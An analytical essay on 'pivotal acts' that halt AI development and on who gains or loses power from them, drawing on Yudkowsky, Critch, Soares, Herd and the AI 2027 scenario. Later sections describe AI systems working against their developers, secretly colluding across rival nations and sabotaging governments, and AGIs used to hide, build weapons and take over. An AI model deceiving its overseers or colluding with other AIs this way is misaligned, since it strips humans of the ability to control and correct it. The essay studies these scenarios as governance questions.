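# Who gains and who loses from a pivotal act that halts AI development

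## Pivotal acts and the question of who gains from a halt

In AI safety debates, a pivotal act is an action that lastingly removes the danger of others building an AI that nobody can control. People who discuss such acts usually assume that someone would carry them out with their own powerful AI. The best-known versions halt AI development everywhere else. Such a halt changes both the level of danger and who holds power. One group may keep a working AI while its rivals lose theirs and everybody else stays at roughly their present wealth and influence. Critics consider this a serious objection to pivotal acts. Defenders answer that any freeze is better than a race that could kill everyone.

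Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all of it. An AI is aligned if it reliably does what its developers or users intend. An AI could be perfectly aligned in this sense and still serve a company or government that most people would not trust with it.

### Why one careful success may not be enough

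Even if a careful group builds an aligned AGI, a careless group may later build an unaligned one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone, that this danger grows over time. The graphics chips (GPUs) that train AI are everywhere, and researchers keep improving and publishing the algorithms, so actors with less and less of the world's computing power become able to build AGI. He estimates that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do so too. If all the powerful actors held back together, they would only postpone this, unless hardware and software progress both stopped completely worldwide.

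Yudkowsky argues that the careful group also cannot settle for a weak and harmless system. He gives the example of a sponge, which is very safe but does nothing to stop a competitor who catches up six months later. He concludes that while only one or a few groups have AGI, they must use it for a single task large enough to prevent anyone else from building an AGI that destroys the world.

The lags of six months or two years are Yudkowsky's own estimates, and he gives no data for them. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch restates the argument in three steps and rejects the last. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction unless its builders align it with great care. He also agrees that if the first group succeeds and other projects keep running, one of them will probably cause extinction eventually, though he would say that "the world" allows them to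 run, rather than "the group". He denies that the first group should therefore use its AGI to destroy other people's hardware. He argues that a company on the way to AGI will probably develop other surprising capabilities first, which it can show to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology.

One commenter on Critch's essay doubted even the part that Critch accepts, arguing that a safe AGI in the lead might protect people without stopping anyone's research, by supplying vaccines, deterring attackers and helping rivals reach agreements. Another thought that supporters of pivotal acts commit no fallacy and are just much more pessimistic about persuading global institutions to act. If that is right, the case for a pivotal act depends as much on predictions about politics as on predictions about technology.

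### What counts as pivotal, and what "minimal" measures

Yudkowsky defines a pivotal act on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles, as one that will make "a large positive difference a billion years later". The Arbital article, *Pivotal act*, dates from 2015, according to the LessWrong writer Raemon in *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, but the term spread quickly only after MIRI released a set of conversations in 2021. The word "pivotal" at first also covered catastrophes of the same size. Researchers repeatedly found they had no precise term for the good events alone, and by late 2021 they had narrowed the word to "good events that upset the current gameboard", meaning events that settle a win or make one drastically more likely.

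The bar for a pivotal act is deliberately high. Yudkowsky compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for fatal. A card that raises the red share of the remaining aces from 10% to 90% is pivotal. A card that raises the chance of a red ace from 50% to 51% is highly desirable but not pivotal. Curing cancer is not pivotal either.

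Some acts that qualify as pivotal would stop nobody. Yudkowsky's list of candidates on Arbital includes greatly enhancing human intelligence, and copying human researchers into computers that run them fast enough to do centuries of unhurried work on alignment. But the list also includes a limited AI that prevents all hostile superintelligences from arising. The question of who loses is more pressing there, because such an AI would have to stop other people's projects. Yudkowsky considers a world government with powerful monitoring of dangerous technologies only a borderline case.

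The definition concerns the total value of the far future. It doesn't specify who controls the AI afterwards or how people divide the next century's wealth, so an act could leave one company in charge of the world for decades and still qualify, provided that the long run went well. The definition also rules out most short pauses. Raemon complains that people stretch the term to cover anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter on his post allows that a delay can count if it lasts as long as necessary, or if someone has a second plan that turns the time into a lasting success. A six-year delay would be enough for a plan that needs six years. Either way, the freeze has to last until somebody has solved the underlying problem. Nobody knows how long that would take, and the effects on wealth and power would last at least as long as the freeze.

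Writers in this debate often speak of a "minimal" pivotal act, where "minimal" describes how much the AI must be able to do. MIRI (2017), in a fundraising statement that sets out its strategy, called for a "minimal aligned AGI", an aligned system with the fewest capabilities that would suffice to end the period of acute risk, on the grounds that every further capability makes alignment harder. Arbital's *Minimality principle* similarly holds that the least dangerous plan is the one that needs the least dangerous thinking from the AI, which may well differ from the plan with the fewest risky physical actions. Even the least an AI must do to prevent rival AGI may be a great deal. Yudkowsky's stock example, burning every GPU in the world, is in his view only a mild overestimate of the power required.

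MIRI proposed a stable period after the acute danger had passed, in which people could work out what long-run future they want. It thought anyone who rushed to fix one particular vision in place would probably make catastrophic mistakes. Its conditions for the project that ended the danger included trustworthy command and a commitment to the common good, and it believed in 2017 that no existing project met them all. That partly addresses the worry about power. But the statement leaves the stable period to "relevant actors", who are to accumulate whatever capabilities and knowledge they need, and MIRI does not specify who these actors are or who would choose them.

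### Two separate charges

People who object that a pivotal act is not neutral may be making either of two complaints.

The monopoly charge is that the company, state or group that carries out the act (the executor) keeps a capability that everyone else loses. In the plan Critch criticizes, a team with an aligned AGI keeps it while forcibly shutting down all other AGI projects. The team does this by hacking them, sending tiny robots to destroy their hardware, generating media campaigns against them, or threatening to do such things. Critch mostly objects to the harm that intending the act does beforehand. Competitors who learn of the plan fear for their safety, so they race harder and take more risks to keep some control over the future.

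A commenter under the LessWrong copy of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* argued that every government would regard the executor as an enemy immediately after the act. Unless the executor could defend itself, they would destroy it and rebuild the chip factories. It would therefore need an AI able to defeat all the world's militaries, and to keep society from collapsing it would probably have to become the government, or take over or win over the existing ones. These guesses are plausible, but each depends on the one before, and the argument is considerably weaker if major governments support the halt from the start. If they don't, it casts doubt on the idea that the executor could act once and then retire, because the halt would last only while somebody strong enough kept enforcing it.

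Some writers want to keep the aim of a pivotal act without giving one actor a monopoly. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), Critch argues that humanity as a whole should still make a large change of course, but he is concerned about getting all of that change from a single person, institution or AI system. In *Pivotal Acts might Not be What You Think they are* (2023), Mayer complains that many readers confuse the concept with a dystopian plan to take over the world with AGI, and offers an example that he says has no monolithic control structure. If such versions could work, the monopoly objection would apply to one way of carrying out a pivotal act but not to its goal.

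The entrenchment charge is that a freeze preserves inequalities that existed before it. The charge applies even if the executor does not become dominant. If every AI laboratory closed on the same day and the executor erased its own system as well, the countries with the most money, weapons and computing power would still have them, while poorer countries would have lost one possible way of catching up. These incumbents would gain protection from being overtaken.

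The entrenchment charge depends on what AI progress would otherwise have done. A freeze protects incumbents if progress would have lifted poor countries or changed the ranking of rich ones, but if progress would have widened the gaps, a freeze preserves a smaller inequality than the one that was coming. A long enough freeze could also lead to lock-in, where a distribution of power or values becomes very hard to change. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that it is fairly likely that events within present lifetimes can have lasting effects on the course of the future. On that view, a country's position at the start of a freeze could matter long after the freeze ended.

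A halt can give its executor a monopoly on AGI without preserving existing inequalities between countries, or the reverse. For example, a small, poor state that stopped everyone else and kept its own AGI would have a monopoly, but it would also have overturned the old order. The two problems also need different remedies. Sharing or destroying the executor's AI would end the monopoly but do nothing for countries that were already poor. Transferring money to those countries might ease the old inequalities, but the executor would remain as dominant as before.

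### Selective halts, general halts and caps

How far each charge applies depends on whom the halt stops. A selective halt stops everyone except the executor, so the executor's lead grows, and it grows faster if the executor keeps improving its own system. A general halt also stops the executor and leaves existing gaps in AI capability about the same. A cap forbids anyone to go above a fixed level but lets those below it catch up, so the leaders can't pull further ahead and the gap can shrink. It may not shrink, because a country allowed to catch up may still lack the chips, electricity and engineers to do so.

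These categories describe what happens in practice, regardless of what the announcement or treaty says. A general halt needs enforcement, and if the enforcer keeps an advanced AI to find violators, the halt is selective, with the enforcer exempt. Conversely, an executor that stops its rivals and then dismantles its own AI turns a selective halt into a general one. The effects also depend on whether a freeze only prevents new systems or also removes those that people already use.

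### Gains and losses need a baseline

A freeze favours someone if they do better under it than they would under some alternative, which serves as the baseline. People on opposite sides of this dispute often have different baselines in mind without saying so.

The simplest baseline is the day before the freeze. People can check it by counting who owned which chips and models. It shows the monopoly charge clearly, because an executor that wrecks its rivals' systems leaves them worse off than they were before the freeze and gains relative to them even if it owns nothing new. It hardly shows the entrenchment charge, since the complaint there is that nothing changes.

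Defenders of pivotal acts usually compare a freeze with the race that would otherwise have happened, in which nobody stops because others might not. On Arbital, Yudkowsky counts uploading fifty researchers as an improvement over a default in which the same fifty are in an equal-speed arms race with the rest of the world. This comparison is reasonable if the situation before the freeze could not have lasted anyway. But nobody observes the race that a freeze prevents. Someone who expects that race to end in extinction will conclude that nearly everyone gains from nearly any freeze, while someone who expects broad prosperity will see a freeze as a heavy loss, especially for the poor.

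A third possible baseline is a fair distribution of wealth, power and access to AI. Using it requires a definition of fairness, and people disagree about that at least as much as they disagree about AI. It also doesn't show whether a freeze caused a country to have less than its fair share, since the shortfall can have other causes.

A general halt could help or harm a poor country, depending on what it is compared with. Suppose the country has no AI companies of its own, earns much of its foreign income from call centres, and rents some AI services from abroad. The halt leaves those services running and forbids anything more advanced, so the country is no better or worse off than the day before. If the race would have led foreign companies to automate the call centres, with few of the benefits reaching the people who had worked there, the halt helps the country compared with the race. It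 harms the country compared with a fair distribution, in which the country would own part of the new technology and share in the medical advances, because it closes a route to that share. If the race would instead have brought cheap diagnosis and teaching to villages without a doctor or a school, and had not ended in catastrophe, the halt would harm the country compared with the race too.

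## Destroying rivals' AI hardware while keeping one's own system

Arguments about who would gain from a pivotal act usually start from Yudkowsky's example of an AI that burns every GPU in the world. If the actor responsible keeps its own system, this is the most selective kind of halt, because that actor has a working AGI and nobody else has the hardware to build one.

### An illustration of the power required

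Yudkowsky uses burning GPUs as an example of how powerful an AI would have to be to stop everyone else, not as a proposal. He gave the example in September 2021, in an online conversation with the AI researcher Richard Ngo, and again in *AGI Ruin*. He thinks it would be a poor choice in practice because the system would have to act safely across the whole open world, and aligning it for that would be needlessly difficult. He told Ngo that he had another act in mind that would be easier to align an AI for, but he did not name it. He expected people to find that act just as politically unacceptable.

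This makes it harder to judge who would gain. Critics can only examine the stand-in, and the act Yudkowsky would actually recommend might differ in ways that affect the answer, such as whether the executor keeps its AI afterwards.

Yudkowsky told Ngo why he thinks the act requires such a powerful AI. In the best case, he expects only a few actors to have AGI for three months to two years, and they would have to stop everyone else in that time. If a weak AI or no AI were enough, people could do it now, but he knows of no such act. Ngo suggested discussing a different use of the first AGI, making progress on alignment faster than humans can. Yudkowsky replied that this would require an AI that writes AI code and models human psychology in great detail. He considers those abilities more dangerous than engineering, so he would have the executor carry out some other pivotal act first.

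Their disagreement affects who would lose. If an AI solved alignment and its owners published the solution, rivals would lose nothing and could use it too. In Yudkowsky's order of events, rivals' hardware would be destroyed before such a solution was shared.

### Why the executor's advantage would last

The argument that the act creates a monopoly is that people can rebuild chips, so somebody has to enforce the halt. Enforcing it requires a capability that rivals lack, since they would otherwise resist or evade it. Whoever carries out the act therefore stays ahead for as long as the halt lasts.

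Supporters of pivotal acts mostly accept that destroyed hardware can be rebuilt. In a LessWrong discussion in late 2021, one participant said that even the loss of every chip factory on Earth would not be pivotal, because within a generation people would have rebuilt the factories or improved algorithms enough to run AGI on old hardware. Another participant said that burning the GPU clusters would count only if it also prevented anyone from building new systems with more than one networked GPU, which would suspend AGI development "indefinitely pending an unlock". Whoever controlled the unlock would decide when everyone else may resume.

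A shorter halt would avoid this. Someone in the same discussion said that if he expected AI to kill everyone within six months to two years, he would gladly count a ten-year delay as pivotal, because researchers would have five to twenty times as long to solve alignment. An executor with that aim could act once and enforce nothing afterwards, and its advantage would shrink as the factories reopened. But the danger would return at the same pace, whether or not anyone had solved alignment.

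The claim that enforcement needs a superior capability is well supported if the executor acts by force. Commenters pointed out that ordinary processors can do some of the work of GPUs, and that chip designers would study what the enforcement system looked for and design around it. The executor would have to keep adapting to clever, well-funded opponents. A defender of the idea agreed that the executor might need to make further moves, but said it would have the capability to make them. This reasonably answers the worry that the halt would fail, but it also implies that the executor would still have its superior AI years later.

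The claim is much weaker if other countries consent. If the governments of the main chip-producing countries supported the halt, inspectors and customs officials could do most of the enforcing, and nobody would need an AI that the others lacked. One LessWrong commenter remarked that a pivotal act the whole world agreed on would simply be regulation. Critch's alternative in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* relies on similar consent. He accepts that involving many institutions takes more coordination, but expects the risks to be less extreme.

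One of Critch's examples is an "AI immune system", a far more secure internet with devices around the world that would shut down equipment running rogue AI. Yudkowsky asked him who would run this system, how they would monitor every computer, and what they would do to countries that refused. Yudkowsky called it a global dictatorship, and said he talks about burning GPUs to be frank about how frightening such measures are. His questions are fair, because spreading the equipment across many countries doesn't settle who commands it. But several governments could share command, each with a veto over the equipment's use.

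Some supporters prefer less destructive acts. One commenter suggested using AGI to create fast-running copies of the best human thinkers, who would watch AI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happened. Ordinary people would lose much less than if all the computers were destroyed, since those computers also organise supply chains and do a lot of other useful work. However, the executor would be at least as dominant, because it would have to watch everybody continuously and the fast thinkers would be working for it.

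The team might also lose its advantage to a government. A participant in the 2021 discussion expected the nearest government to arrest the team and confiscate its AGI as soon as the act occurred. Yudkowsky admitted that he saw no realistic way for a team to get into the required position. The best he could imagine was Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, making an emergency pact with the government of Singapore. The other participant doubted that Singapore could keep the system, because larger governments would be tempted to seize it and Singapore would face enormous legal and diplomatic pressure after destroying so much of other people's property.

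Somebody replied that Singapore would be a less attractive target for threats if its ally could find and melt any object. That may be true, but the executor's safety would then depend on being able to destroy things other than GPUs. An executor with that ability that survived the aftermath would have a lasting military advantage over everyone else. The American monopoly on atomic bombs, by comparison, ended after four years, when the Soviet Union tested its own.

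### If the executor's own chips are destroyed too

Taken literally, "burning all GPUs" includes the executor's own. If its AI needs GPUs to run, the executor loses its AGI, nobody can enforce the halt, and everyone starts rebuilding. The executor would keep an advantage, although this outcome looks much fairer, because it would still know how to build an aligned AGI and might have stored a copy of the trained system. It would probably be first again once chips were available, and would then regain its monopoly after some years without it, unless it had published its methods or other people had found their own.

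Suppose instead that the executor leaves behind an automatic system that prevents anyone from making new AI chips and does nothing else. If only the executor can turn the system off, the executor can restart its own AI work whenever it likes while everyone else waits, so it keeps the option of a monopoly. If nobody can turn the system off, the halt applies to everyone and the executor has given up its advantage. But then nobody could end the halt after solving alignment, or correct the system if it began destroying the wrong machines. The system would also have to recognise new chip designs for decades without updates, which makes it less plausible that it could be so simple.

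A switch that several governments had to operate together would avoid both problems, provided they could agree on when to use it. The executor would then have only the power of its own vote. It would also have to give up its superior AI before the others could rely on the arrangement, because an actor strong enough to impose the halt could probably take back the switch.

### If the AI can do only one task

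An AI that could only stop AI projects would be much less useful for dominating trade, medicine or science. In the 2021 conversation, Ngo defended the related idea that an AI could become far better than people at proving theorems without having goals about the wider world. Yudkowsky allowed that a system might prove a theorem only slightly beyond human reach by combining many shallow patterns, but he did not think this would extend to tasks like helping to solve alignment.

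He thinks capabilities generally come in bundles. A system that can drive red cars can also drive blue cars, because the skills are nearly the same. Its builders might train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but they could not build it without the ability. In the LessWrong discussion, he applied this reasoning to the GPU example. He wrote that if an AI could safely find and melt all the world's GPU farms, it would probably not be very much harder to have it melt other things, or show convincingly that it could.

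If Yudkowsky is right about capabilities, the GPU-burning AI would be a general weapon, limited to one use only by its training and instructions. Other countries would have to trust the executor never to change those instructions. Yudkowsky was explaining why alignment is hard, but his argument is also one of the better ones against the executor having this power.

If he is wrong and a true single-task AI is possible, the monopoly is narrower. The executor could not use the system to design drugs or run companies, so it wouldn't necessarily grow richer than everyone else. But the executor could still destroy any country's AI hardware whenever it chose, and could threaten to do so in an unrelated dispute. Banks, hospitals and armies that depended on that hardware would be exposed for as long as the system existed.

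### Four actors under different halts

This example uses invented numbers to compare the kinds of halt. Four actors, the leader, the runner-up, the latecomer and the outsider, have AI capability of 100, 80, 30 and 0. Their other wealth and arms are worth 40, 30, 20 and 10. The table adds each actor's two numbers, which assumes that a point of AI capability is worth as much as a point of anything else. Percentages are each actor's share of the total, rounded.

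| Actor | Before | Selective halt by the leader | General halt that removes all AI | Cap at 50, everyone reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 100 + 40 = 140 (45%) | 100 + 40 = 140 (70%) | 0 + 40 = 40 (40%) | 50 + 40 = 90 (30%) |
| Runner-up | 80 + 30 = 110 (35%) | 0 + 30 = 30 (15%) | 0 + 30 = 30 (30%) | 50 + 30 = 80 (27%) |
| Latecomer | 30 + 20 = 50 (16%) | 0 + 20 = 20 (10%) | 0 + 20 = 20 (20%) | 50 + 20 = 70 (23%) |
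| Outsider | 0 + 10 = 10 (3%) | 0 + 10 = 10 (5%) | 0 + 10 = 10 (10%) | 50 + 10 = 60 (20%) |

Under the selective halt, the leader's share rises from 45% to 70% even though it acquires nothing new. If it then doubled its AI capability to 200, its share would be 80%. The runner-up loses the most. The outsider's share rises slightly, from 3% to 5%, but this is hardly a gain, because before the halt it could bargain with the runner-up if the leader treated it badly, and afterwards no other actor is nearly as strong as the leader.

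The general halt in the table removes existing AI as well as new projects, which returns everyone to the old ranking of 40, 30, 20 and 10. The leader loses 100 points, more than anyone else, and the latecomer and the outsider both end up with larger shares than before. If a general halt only forbade new systems, everyone would keep what they had, and the leader would stay at 140 against the outsider's 10. The entrenchment charge is therefore stronger against that version than against one that also removes existing AI.

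The cap is best for the two weaker actors if they can reach it and the two stronger ones come down to it, but both conditions could fail. If the outsider can't catch up, it stays at 10 while the latecomer rises to 70. The outsider's share is then only 4%, less than half its share when nobody has AI. If the cap lets existing systems continue, the leader stays at 140, with twice the AI capability of anyone who catches up.

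Who carries out the halt also matters. If the latecomer could stop the other three and keep its own AI, it would have 50 against the leader's 40 and move from third place to first. But if stopping everyone takes as much power as Yudkowsky thinks, the actor with the strongest AI is most likely to manage it. Who gains therefore depends on how the halt is designed, and a selective halt imposed by force will usually favour whoever was already ahead. These numbers don't include the chance that continued racing kills all four, which could make even the outsider prefer the selective halt.

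### How rivals respond when they expect a shutdown

Critch objects to planning a forcible shutdown because of its effects on the planners as well as their rivals. He predicts that a laboratory with such a plan would need staff who tolerate an adversarial attitude to the rest of the world. Neighbouring institutions would stop cooperating with it, and its staff would trust each other less as the team grew. Once they had a powerful AI, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could stop them or defend themselves.

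Critch also predicts that word of the plan would get out, for instance when employees changed jobs. Competitors would then race harder, because they would want a chance to apply their own ideas about safety and might fear that an attack on their hardware would injure people. He gives no example of a laboratory where any of this happened. He wrote that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not appear to hold the pivotal-act view.

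Critch thinks humanity should develop ways of disabling hardware in emergencies, such as when an AI has escaped onto the internet or a country is building AGI recklessly, but he objects to AGI companies planning to build and use such tools themselves. A public body with the same power might frighten competitors less, though presumably only if they trusted it more than they trust each other.

A LessWrong commenter argued that if pivotal acts became the standard plan, every developer would know that it had only one chance. None would trust the others to get the act right, or to stop at one act once they alone had AI power. A supporter of pivotal acts replied that people who accepted the idea might mostly cooperate, leaving a race only against those who want to accelerate AI regardless. The commenter answered that developers already race because each believes the others would handle AI badly.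 Both agreed that rules strict enough to stop people from training AI on home computers look rather authoritarian, so the problem of trusting the enforcer also arises without a pivotal act.

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that compete to build the first powerful AI and can save time by neglecting safety. More teams, or more enmity between them, can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. A plan to destroy competitors' systems would give them good reason to dread losing, and in the model this sort of enmity leads teams to neglect safety.

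A note on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Claim*, focuses on whether the winner can stop everyone else. Two equally capable developers each decide whether to race or hold back. In one version, the first safe AI takes control of all other AI development, so the world gambles on only one system even if both developers race. In the other, nobody can stop anybody, so the world gambles on two systems if both race. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each system has a 50% chance of killing everyone, and that each developer values extinction at −100, the present situation at 0, winning at 80, and a rival's safe victory at 40. The average results for one developer are then as follows.

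| What the developers do | Winner can stop all others | Nobody can stop others |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | −10 | −10 |
| It holds back while its rival races | −30 | −30 |
| Both race | −20 | −60 |

A developer that expects its rival to race does better by racing too if the winner can stop everyone (−20 rather than −30), but by holding back if nobody can stop anybody (−30 rather than −60). The prospect of a pivotal act thus gives both developers a reason to race that they would otherwise lack, but it also lowers the chance that a race between them ends in extinction from 75% to 50%. Critch and Yudkowsky can both be right in this game, and which effect matters more depends on how likely the developers were to race anyway.

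Even when the winner can stop everyone, both developers could hold back. Neither gains by racing alone, since −10 is worse than 0. *Claim* suggests that this restraint would not survive small mistakes, but says its results were not checked carefully. With the numbers above, the restraint would survive quite large mistakes, because holding back is the better choice as long as the rival's chance of racing is below one half.

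*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 essay, argues that restraint is possible in a similar model, where the first superintelligence can defeat or prevent all later ones. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by building, whatever the other does. The essay finds that this is true of the AI race only when the probability of catastrophe is below W / (W + D), where W is the value of winning and D is the harm from a catastrophe. For someone who considers catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 10%. Above it, neither side wants to build if it is confident that the other won't.

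A worse outcome for the loser leaves this threshold unchanged, but each side then needs more confidence that its rival will hold back before doing so itself. Suppose, in the same model, that catastrophe has a probability of 20%, winning is worth 1 and catastrophe is worth −9. If coming second is worth −1, a side should hold back when it thinks its rival is at least 44% likely to do the same. If coming second is worth −5, perhaps because the winner would wreck the loser's systems and dictate terms afterwards, the required confidence rises to 71%. A credible plan for a forcible shutdown would therefore leave room for a mutual pause but make it harder to agree on one.

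The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* is more pessimistic about the United States and China. It describes a situation in which both governments know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other getting it first, because the winner's monopoly would be practically permanent. This reasoning works if each government is sure the other will race, because it then faces the catastrophe whether or not it races too, and the danger gives it little reason to hold back. But if the other side would really stop, a government could remove the danger by stopping as well. The disagreement with the 2026 essay is therefore largely about whether Washington and Beijing could convince each other that they had stopped.

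The weaker side could also pause its own AI development. *Pause from behind* considers a race whose winner either controls the world or loses control of an AI that kills everyone, and assumes that pausing makes the second outcome less likely. It argues that under certain conditions the laggard should be the one to pause, even though the leader may then control the world, and calls this "Losing Heroically". Pausing would make sense for the laggard only if it expected life under the leader to be tolerable. It might ask the leader to promise to share the benefits, but it would also want to know what the leader planned to do with that control.

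### Leaving the future to others

Nate Soares, then the executive director of MIRI, addressed that worry in a 2022 essay. He had often heard people ask whether a small part of humanity should have so much control over the future. He answered that a competent worldwide collaboration would be better, but because there was none, the task fell to whoever happened to be able to prevent extinction. He also doubted that a committee would do it well.

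Soares agrees that this small group must not decide how the future goes, and tells its members to "intentionally not leave your fingerprints on the future". He thinks they should end the immediate danger and then hand the larger questions to some healthy process that leaves room for moral growth. He does not want anyone's present values locked in, whether a company's, a government's or a nation's, and asks readers to imagine that the Romans had permanently fixed their morals two thousand years ago.

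He gives several reasons why this could work. Once nobody can destroy the world at short notice, people can take as long as they need to choose. Alignment researchers have already thought a lot about how to hand over such decisions, and they generally take egalitarianism and moral humility for granted. A group able to solve alignment would have shown unusual competence and good sense, which he thinks goes together with a willingness to give up control. Most people would do badly by their own standards if they locked in their current morals, so a thoughtful group would not want to.

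This is a good answer to the complaint that the executor would impose its values, at least as an aim for the executor. It is incomplete because somebody has to choose the process. Giving every person a vote would favour different outcomes from giving every state a vote, and a process that gave weight to animals or future people would favour others again. One commenter on the essay was also troubled that keeping the future free leaves terrible suffering possible, while a promise to prevent it permanently would itself lock in a value.

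Soares answers much less of the separate complaint about power. An executor could decline to impose any moral view and still keep its AI. It would then decide when the danger had passed, which process counted as healthy and whether to obey the result. In the four-actor example, the leader could sincerely intend to let everyone deliberate in peace, but AI capabilities would remain 100, 0, 0 and 0 throughout, so the other three could argue with the leader but not force it to keep its word.

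Soares bases his trust mostly on the character of alignment researchers. He may be right about the people he knows, but the researchers might not be in control. Their company's owners could overrule them, or a government could seize the system, as the participant in the 2021 discussion expected. The link he sees between competence and restraint is also a guess that nobody has been able to test on people with this much power.

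How long the executor holds power also matters. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum imagined an AI-supported dictator who rules for a thousand years before humanity recovers and goes on to a good future. Over the very long run, this might count as a success, and no values would have been locked in for good, but it would not help the people who lived and died under the dictator. To answer the complaint about power, the executor would have to accept limits during the period of protection, such as a fixed condition for ending its monopoly and outsiders who could enforce it. Those outsiders would need some way to overcome the executor's AI, which would be strong enough to stop everyone else.

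## A leading project that enforces a moratorium and promises to share

An executor that keeps its AI could try to make the halt acceptable by offering everyone else part of what the AI produces. Two detailed scenarios describe how this might go. In one, the first government with an obedient AGI forbids all other AGIs and promises to use its own for the good of the world. In the other, the United States merges its AI companies into one project, signs a treaty with China and helps to end world poverty. In both scenarios, wealth spreads widely, but a very small group is in charge for at least some time.

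### A moratorium enforced by the first AGI

Seth Herd's LessWrong post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) assumes that researchers succeed in aligning AGI. Herd expects the first AGIs to follow their owners' orders rather than pursue the good of humanity. He thinks such an AI is easier to build, and that its owners can correct mistakes as they go. He also thinks people who run AGI projects like power and prefer their own values to an average of everyone's.

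Herd worries that many people would soon own such AGIs, and that the AGIs would learn to improve themselves without human help. Sooner or later, someone would order one to hide, build factories and weapons in secret, and take over. Herd believes the first to attack would probably win. Decent owners would hesitate to give such an order, so he fears the worst owner would give it first. He thinks a handful of governments with AGIs could keep the peace for a while, but not indefinitely.

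In the original post, Herd doubted that the first owners would stop everybody else. He expects AI to improve fairly gradually, so the first AGI could not melt GPUs with tiny robots. Its owners would have to hack into rival projects and then monitor the world for new ones, which could fail or escalate to nuclear war. A commenter objected that if the first attacker is likely to win, an AGI must also be able to stop its rivals. Herd agreed that the same abilities would serve both purposes, but replied that the owners might still put off a risky act until it became bloodier, or until somebody worse carried it out. After the discussion, he concluded that the first groups with AGI would probably try to stop the others, even at considerable risk.

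He then described how this could go well. Government officials talk to the first AGI, realise how dangerous the situation is, and call for a nominally voluntary worldwide moratorium. They know this will be hugely unpopular, so they promise that the existing AGI will benefit everyone. They immediately use it to find and sabotage projects in other countries. If sabotage isn't enough, they use force, perhaps including assassinations and attacks for which they frame anti-AGI groups.

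Herd expects the government to keep its promise only "halfway". The AGI develops weapons and factories for the government that controls it while helping other governments with their most pressing problems, such as growing food or cooling the climate. But the other countries fall further behind militarily each year, and the moratorium forbids them to build the technology that might let them catch up.

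In the last stage, the government stops any "enterprising sociopath" from taking personal control and becoming "god-emperor for eternity". Its leaders realise that somebody will eventually succeed if the AI keeps obeying human orders, so they use it to create an AI with good values of its own and hand the world over to it. The new AI watches everyone to prevent them from building a rival AI, but otherwise people live extremely well.

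Herd's remedy for concentrated human power is thus to take the power away from humans altogether. This depends on leaders choosing to give up unmatched power that they could keep. Herd presents this as a hope and asks readers to help him work out how likely people are to do it.

Several commenters doubted that the leading project would share. One thought that an AI capable of a pivotal act could probably also enforce one country's dominance over the world, perhaps permanently. He considered this a reason to support a pause, and preferred a world where many actors have AGI and defence is easier than attack. Another pointed out that rule by a single power has historically been bad for everyone else, especially when the ruler risked little by mistreating them. Herd called this an excellent point. The second commenter also said that people find it hard to accept a certain loss now to avoid a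 possible catastrophe later, and that many warnings of catastrophe have proved false.

A commenter also objected to the final hand-over, arguing that nobody could undo it if the AI had the wrong values, and that people don't agree on the right ones. He was more hopeful about an AI that takes its instructions from something like a United Nations commission. Humans could then change their minds, but there would again be the question of which humans should give the instructions.

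### The slowdown ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is fiction written as a forecast, a month-by-month story about the arrival of superintelligence with two alternative endings. It was published by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that Daniel Kokotajlo founded after leaving OpenAI. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Lifland says they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, though he accepts that any particular detailed story may be unlikely. The team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, which can expose steps that make no sense but can't show how real leaders would behave with a superintelligence at their command.

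In the "race" ending, humanity goes extinct. The "slowdown" ending begins in October 2027, when the leading American company, the fictional OpenBrain, has good reason to suspect that its best AI is working against it. A committee of company managers and government officials votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts the system off and replaces it with a weaker one whose reasoning people can read.

OpenBrain loses its lead over China as a result. To restore it, the president shuts down the AGI projects of the five strongest American competitors and sells most of their chips to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. Within the United States, this is a selective halt. The competitors' leaders, who are best placed to resist it, go along because they get a place in the merged project and a share of control.

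An Oversight Committee then runs the American system. It consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. The committee's checks are useful, but they mainly protect the members from each other. The full committee has to approve any change to the AI's goals, and every member can read the others' conversations with it, so that nobody can use the AI to plot in secret.

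China has only a fifth of OpenBrain's computing power and fears falling behind permanently. It wants both countries to slow down and considers war if the Americans refuse. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator, but neither government trusts the other to comply, so they agree on nothing. In February 2028 the president decides to try to defeat China outright, and two months later OpenBrain has a superintelligence. The "slowdown" lasts a few months and is never a worldwide moratorium.

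China's best AI is secretly disloyal to China, and in July 2028 it offers the American AI a deal. They agree that the American AI will get most of the resources in space and the Chinese AI the rest. In exchange for a few per cent more of those resources, the Chinese AI will let the Americans overthrow the Chinese government. The two AIs also draft a public peace treaty that appears to give both countries nearly everything they want. The American AI tells the White House about the whole arrangement, but the Chinese AI tells Beijing only about the treaty. Both countries then replace their chips with new ones that run only AIs committed to enforcing the agreement, and no later order can override this.

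China gets peace for a while, but in 2030 its AIs sabotage the government's attempts to suppress pro-democracy protests, and a bloodless coup leads to elections. Other countries have little influence on any of this. European governments have failed to build a competitive AI, and people in the Middle East, Africa and South America have watched their countries become irrelevant. But basic incomes and foreign aid end poverty even in developing countries. Many countries then join a world government that is called the United Nations but is obviously under American control.

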